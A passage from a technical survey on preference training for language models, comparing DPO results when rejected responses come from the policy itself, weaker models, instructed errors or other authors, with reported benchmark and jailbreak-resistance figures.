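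These results concern natural errors, so the objection also applies to training against a model's own mistakes. The results don't carry over to every staged error. Wang, Lu and colleagues exclude factual, mathematical and logical mistakes, because a reverse pair would reward a falsehood. For the caption that calls all events simultaneous, the existing instruction to describe them that way would serve as the reverse prompt, and the pair would train the captioner to follow it.

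Errors of form are more suitable. Several error types in MediPhi's dataset concern length or detail, and an answer that is too short for one prompt may be right for another that asks for brevity. The altered questions in *Self-Taught Evaluators* would fit even better, since each rejected answer already comes with a question it answers well. Neither study used its data this way.

### A weaker model in place of a bad instruction

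Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, get their bad examples from a weaker model making an honest attempt. Their starting point is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher scores every token of it. With π* as the teacher, π_θ as the student and s_t as the prompt plus the tokens so far, the reward for token y_t is

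$$R_t = \log \pi^*(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. Hwang and colleagues keep this reward but have a smaller model, which they call the negative policy, write some or all of the responses. With π_n for that model, the average reward at each position is

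$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_n}[R_t] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

Each D_KL is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the weak model is closer to the student than to the teacher, the average is negative, and training mostly lowers the probability of the weak model's outputs.

Unlike DPO's, this push stops once the student's probability for a token matches the teacher's. Suppose the weak model writes a token to which the student gives a probability of 20 per cent and the teacher 5 per cent. The reward is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39, so the token becomes less likely. The reward reaches zero when the student also gives it 5 per cent, and turns positive if the student goes lower. A token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, even though a weak model wrote it, whereas DPO's rejected term pushes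 down good and bad parts of a response alike.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 56.3 in mathematics when Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the responses, compared with 48.3 under ordinary distillation. Its coding score rose from 27.2 to 31.1 and its science score from 37.2 to 41.5. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the gains over 13 benchmarks were only about 2 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 1 point for a 4-billion-parameter one. Responses from models stronger than the student lowered accuracy, so changing the source of the responses does not by itself explain the improvement.

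Hwang and colleagues also tried to make the student produce bad responses itself. On four tests, ordinary distillation averaged 42.9. Prompting the student to solve problems at an elementary-school level raised the average to 43.9, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, raised it to 43.8. Removing three of the student's layers lowered the average to 42.1. Using bad responses from the separate weak model raised it to 46.3.

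In this setting, natural attempts by a weaker model were more useful than responses from a student instructed to perform badly. However, the instructions only asked for a simple style of solution, which need not be wrong, and Hwang and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked for particular mistakes.

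## Experiments that compare a model's own mistakes with errors from elsewhere

Other experiments compare training a model against its own mistakes with training it against mistakes made by another model or a person. They don't vary whether the mistakes were instructed, so they are only partly relevant to instructed errors. An instructed error usually differs from the policy's own errors both because its wording is off-policy and because whoever wrote the instruction chose the kind of mistake. Natural errors from other sources can show how much off-policy wording hurts training, but they provide much less evidence about the harm from requesting the wrong kind of mistake. Many of the experiments also change the chosen response, not just the rejected one.

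### Three results from 2024

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training on fresh samples from the policy with training on older or fixed data. They began with tasks whose true reward they knew. In one, shorter responses were better, so the reference model rarely gave the best response. In another, the best responses were about average in length, and the reference model gave them often. Fresh samples clearly helped when the best responses were rare but made little difference when they were common. The advantage of fresh samples was larger when the fixed data overlapped little with the reference model's usual responses.

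The same study compared DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. DPO did better when good responses were rare and on two sets of real preference data. In the length tasks, DPO on fresh samples from the policy learned fastest. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the rejected term moves most of the probability it frees to responses that are already likely. This is close to the squeezing effect, but they count it as a strength because it lets the policy settle quickly on one good response, though that only works if the likely response is a good one.

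In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) later trained a version of Mistral-7B that had received little training beyond supervised fine-tuning. Pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B produced a clearly better model than pairs sampled from the model itself. The paper attributes this to the quality of Qwen's answers, which a reward model rated far higher. The result seems to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues (2024), whose findings suggest that a weak model needs its own samples most. But Tajwar and colleagues kept drawing new samples during training, so the policy could gradually reach better answers, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues sampled only once, before training began.

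Amrith Setlur and colleagues, also in 2024, studied wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions was about twice as data-efficient as fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions. Adding its incorrect solutions as negatives helped about as much as using eight times the data, but only if the training method scored each step separately. A solution that fails at the sixth step may have five good steps before it, and a loss that penalizes the whole text makes those steps less likely too.

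SCoRe, a 2024 method from Aviral Kumar and colleagues, trains a model to correct its answer on a second attempt. Supervised training on recorded corrections often failed, partly because the recorded mistakes differed from the ones the trained model made. SCoRe instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. The same mismatch could affect preference training. If a developer collects a model's own errors once and trains on them for a long time, even those errors may no longer match the ones it makes.

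### A failed solution and its repair

A newer method called PACE deals with both problems by sampling new mistakes in every round and pairing each with a close correction. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, describe it for mathematics:

1. The policy writes two solutions to a problem.
2. If one is right and the other wrong, they become an ordinary preference pair.
3. If both are wrong, the policy reads one of its failures together with the correct answer and writes a repaired solution.
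4. A filter removes the final answer from the repair and keeps the repair only if the policy reaches the correct answer again from the remaining steps.
5. DPO trains on the repair as the chosen response and the failure as the rejected one.

If a repair keeps the opening steps of the failed attempt word for word, the chosen and rejected terms cancel on those steps, so DPO acts mainly from the first wrong step onwards. This provides some of the step-by-step credit that Setlur and colleagues needed, without requiring step scores.

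After four rounds, PACE had raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on five mathematics tests from 17.9 to 22.2. A common alternative, which samples 16 solutions per problem and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one, reached 20.7. With two samples per problem, the alternative reached 21.7, too close to PACE's score to separate them. PACE and the 16-sample method scored similarly on Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters (57.5 and 57.8) and 8 billion (57.6 and 56.9). On Qwen3-0.6B, without long reasoning, PACE scored lower, at 34.1 compared with 36.3. PACE's main advantage is therefore that it needs only about a fifth of the 16-sample method's computing time.

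The rejected solutions in all these conditions are the policy's own failures, so the comparisons mostly test different chosen solutions. The ablations on Llama are more informative about negatives. Replacing the failures with random negatives lowered the average from 22.2 to 19.8. Fine-tuning on the repairs without negatives lowered it to 11.0, far below the untrained model. Rao, Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage over random negatives to the failures being hard and on-policy. But random negatives are also less similar to the repairs, so the ablation can't show whether the failures work better because they are closer to the policy or because they are closer to the chosen solutions.

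The repairs are very similar to the failures, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 as measured by a separate text encoder. According to Razin and colleagues, such pairs risk likelihood displacement. Llama's scores still rose over the four rounds, but the encoder's similarity is not the CHES score and may not measure the relevant risk.

Rao, Yu and colleagues also found that sampled solutions can be accepted despite faulty reasoning, because automatic graders usually check only the final answer. Human experts judged 28 per cent of accepted solutions wrong when two attempts had been enough to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. The figure was 49 per cent when it took five to eight attempts, and the better of two judge models caught only about half of those wrong solutions. A developer who keeps sampling until the policy succeeds may therefore reward bad reasoning. Injecting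 an error into a solution that someone has already checked avoids this problem.

### How much the rejected response matters

To test their claim that the chosen response matters most, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. Their clearest results are on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length.

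One experiment on UltraFeedback prompts varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. When the chosen response was always the best of five, the score was 36.5 with the worst response as the rejected one and 33.6 with the second best. When the rejected response was always the worst, the score fell from 36.5 to 25.8 as the chosen response went from the best to the second worst. Changing the chosen response therefore moved the score by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. In a separate test with identical chosen responses, a wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

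This is good evidence that making rejected responses worse adds little. It is weaker evidence about where they should come from, because the ranking measures how bad a response is, not how likely the policy is to write it. Pan and colleagues also tested the source by mixing in rejected responses sampled from the policy. When these made up 10 per cent of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger gain than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected response. The GSM8K score rose from 80.8 to 82.2, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Using 20 per cent brought no further gain.

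When the chosen responses were poor, the same 10 per cent raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.9 points. Negatives from the policy seem to be useful mainly when the chosen responses are already good.

#### Why the policy's samples need a filter

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and used the policy's latest samples as the rejected ones, whatever their quality. They prove that DPO then comes close to plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses, provided β is small. The gradient shows why. When every pair has the same weight, as at the start of training, the rejected term pushes against the average of the following quantity over the policy's samples:

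$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\,1 = 0$$

The pushes on different samples cancel, so the negatives contribute nothing on average. With training on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and fine-tuning scored 35.8. The two scored within a point of each other on four other tests.

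The cancellation stops if a judge keeps only the wrong samples. Let P_wrong be the total probability that the policy gives to wrong responses. The average over the wrong samples is then

$$\frac{1}{P_{\mathrm{wrong}}}\sum_{y\ \mathrm{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\log P_{\mathrm{wrong}}$$

When the negatives are sampled from the policy's own mistakes, the rejected term lowers the policy's total probability of being wrong, and each mistake counts in proportion to how often the policy makes it. Negatives in other proportions lower the probability of a different mix of errors, which can make the policy's most common mistake more likely. This is probably the best theoretical reason for training on a model's own errors. The argument requires an accurate judge and new samples as the policy changes, and it is exact only while the pairs have equal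 weights.

### A weaker model's answers as negatives

The strongest contrary evidence comes from training on pairs in which the policy wrote neither response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it would write.

A first test used UltraFeedback without any answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the same model with DPO to prefer those answers over still weaker ones raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

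They then used the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones. Nobody judged the pairs, so some of the smaller model's answers were probably better. The average still rose by 0.4 points to 64.3. It fell to 63.2 when they reversed the pairs and to 62.7 when they fine-tuned the model on its own answers alone. The gain is small, but the chosen answers were no better than those the model already produced, so the contrast with the weaker answers must have caused it.

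Geng and colleagues also applied the idea to the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an open model built from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT that Pan and colleagues used. Tülu 3's developers collected answers from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and every rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Their model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, and generating the answers took about 6 per cent of the original computation.

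Developers can evidently train a competitive open model without sampling negatives from the policy or using a judge to label answers. As with instructed errors, the labels come from how the developers produced the text, and they are right on average. However, the comparison with Tülu 3 changes the chosen answers, the rejected answers and the labels at once, so it can't show what the policy's own errors would have added.

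Geng and colleagues conclude that chosen answers only have to be about as good as the starting model's, and that beyond that point the gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters most. Pan and colleagues, starting from the same model, found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, better chosen answers added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K, and Geng and colleagues average over many benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs also fit the delta learning hypothesis quite well. Training the model to prefer the second-worst answer to the worst doubled its AlpacaEval score, from 12.7 to 25.8.

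In one of their smaller experiments, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The model normally writes about six per answer, but after this training it wrote 81 on average, turning nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone reduced the number to 4.4. DPO can evidently exaggerate a consistent difference far beyond anything in the data. If instructed errors happen to be slightly shorter or plainer than the chosen answers, the trained model may become much longer-winded or more ornate.

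### When the two answers have different authors

A preference pair can include the policy's own answer and still teach the policy the wrong behavior. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. All the preference data used the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The table shows how many of 100 harmful test requests got an answer that GPT-4o judged fully harmful.

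| Model | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | Model's best answer preferred to its worst | SafeRLHF's original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 10% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 16% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 3% | 25% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 29% | 41% |

The rejected answers in the first two columns of results come from the model being trained, so on-policy negatives did not protect the models in the first column. The original pairs include no answers from these models but gave safer results than the GPT-4o pairs in all six cases, so distance from the policy can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that both answers in an original pair come from models in the Alpaca family, while GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model write very differently.

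Wang, Chen and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4o's answers differ from the model's own in ways that are easy to detect. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, could tell the two apart almost perfectly. It was less accurate when both answers came from the model. DPO's loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell nearly to zero within a few steps, which is consistent with the model having found an easy cue. After that, the pairs would have had almost no weight in training, so the model would have had little chance to learn about safety from them.

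The researchers tried to identify the cue by using human-preferred answers as the chosen responses for one model. The jailbreak rate was initially 51 per cent. It was 49 per cent after they equalised the average lengths, 60 per cent after they removed formatting marks, and 53 per cent after they matched the answers for relevance. Length, formatting and relevance therefore cannot be the main cause.

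The labels may also have contributed. Nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the model's own, and all six models had already had supervised safety training, so some of the rejected answers were probably sound refusals. When a reward model picked the best and worst answers from 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B's jailbreak rate was 30 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the table. General ability hardly varied with the source of the data, so a developer who ran only the usual benchmarks would have missed the safety problem.

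Developers could use linear separability as a quick check for staged errors by fitting a simple classifier to the chosen and rejected texts before training. The classifier would easily identify the instructed captions by the word "while." Wang, Chen and colleagues found that safety was best at moderate separability, and they suggest that pairs which are very hard to separate have weak or contradictory labels. But edited captions may be hard to separate even if every label is right, because a classifier that reads one caption at a time, without the video, can't determine which of two orders of events is correct.

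Who wrote each half of a preference pair may also explain the mixed results in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. On ROUGE-1, plain DPO was the only one of five methods that did better with other customers' reviews as negatives than with model-written ones. Plain DPO's model-written negatives were ordinary samples from the base model, which had not been instructed to write bad reviews.

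In plain DPO, the chosen review is the customer's own, so a negative taken from another customer is also written by a person. The other four methods normally take both the chosen and rejected reviews from a model's samples, so a model-written negative is the better match for them. On ROUGE-1, all five methods did better when both reviews in a pair had the same kind of author. The pattern is weaker on METEOR, another measure of similarity to the real review, where three of the four methods that normally use model samples did better with customers' reviews as negatives.

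Geng and colleagues' pairs also fit this explanation, because each pair came from two models of the same family. But a shared family is not always enough, since pairing larger models' answers with the policy's own in Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiment left the jailbreak rate at 50 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Reweighting off-policy pairs

If off-policy wording is what makes errors from elsewhere less useful, a developer should be able to recover some of the loss by giving less weight to improbable text. *WPO* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, Weighted Preference Optimization. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how probable the responses are under the current policy. For one response, the weight is

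$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens, y_{<t} is the text before token t, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum in the denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. If the policy gives three possible next words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the denominator is 0.46, and the ratio is about 1.3 for the most likely word and 0.22 for the least likely. Wang, Li and colleagues report that weights are usually above 0.9 for a model's own responses and below 0.6 for other models' responses.

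A pair's weight is the same whichever response is the chosen one, so weighting doesn't change the log-odds that DPO fits or the ideal policy. It does change which comparisons dominate a short training run. For the first captioner, trained on instructed negatives, using plain probabilities as weights raises comparisons between a correct and a swapped caption from about 5 per cent of the total to about 22 per cent. Reweighting can't help if the data contain no swapped captions.

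Like Zhang and colleagues' cooling weight, WPO's weight averages over tokens, so it can also overlook a single planted mistake in otherwise natural text.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the weight a reasonable heuristic but not a true correction, which would divide the response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the data. For instructed errors, the generating policy is the captioner with the instruction in its prompt. With the instruction, the simultaneous caption has a probability of 85 per cent and the swapped one 5 per cent. Without it, the probabilities are 2 and 28 per cent. The true correction would therefore count a swapped caption about 240 times as heavily as a simultaneous one, whereas the current policy's probability alone would count it 14 times as heavily.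 A developer with the generating model could calculate this ratio, but over a long response it would be a product of many token ratios and could vary greatly.

### Continuing another model's opening words

Wang, Li and colleagues try to get good answers from a stronger model without taking on its wording. In InCo-DPO, Qwen2.5-72B writes the first two to eight tokens of each answer, and the policy writes the rest. A reward model then picks the best and worst of five such answers to each prompt as the preference pair, so both answers are almost entirely the policy's own text. For comparison, they have the policy reword complete Qwen answers.

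The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. Arena-Hard is another test in which a judge model compares answers to difficult prompts. A dash means the comparison did not include that condition.

| Source of the responses | Average reward | Average weight | DPO: AlpacaEval 2 | DPO: Arena-Hard | WPO: AlpacaEval 2 | WPO: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 | – | – |
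| Qwen's answers, reworded by the policy | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 | 75.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen's opening words, continued by the policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 63.7 |
| The policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 | – | – |

The first three rows have almost the same average reward but differ in how probable the responses are under the policy. DPO's scores rise with that probability, by about 6 points on each test from the first row to the third. This is some of the best evidence that closeness to the policy matters in itself. Quality matters too, because the last two rows have almost the same weight, but the continued answers, which have a higher reward, score about 4 points better.

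WPO's results on Gemma-2 also fit this pattern, as reweighting helped more with data further from the policy, where there was more to correct. It added 7.3 and 4.1 points when the policy had reworded Qwen's answers, but only 1.2 and 2.9 when it had continued Qwen's openings.

On Llama-3-8B, however, reweighting sharply lowered the average over the two tests. With continued openings, plain DPO averaged 44.3 and WPO 32.1. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that WPO makes this model forget what it had learned earlier, but they did not test that. Continuation was more dependable. With plain DPO, it raised Llama-3's average to 44.3, from 41.7 with the policy's own answers. It also did better than either source alone for Gemma-2 with two other sets of prompts and two other strong models.

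Some of continuation's advantage may come from tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues searched for the best opening length and learning rate for their own method but used recommended settings for the policy's own answers. Their method also changes both the chosen and rejected responses, so the gains could come mostly from better chosen answers.

A developer could use continuation to produce deliberate errors by giving the captioner being trained a false opening, such as "A car starts, then", and letting it finish the sentence. The captioner would generate the rest itself, as a model does when APASI has it complete a sentence about an absent object. But the developer would still write the few tokens that contain the mistake, and those are the tokens most likely to be off-policy.
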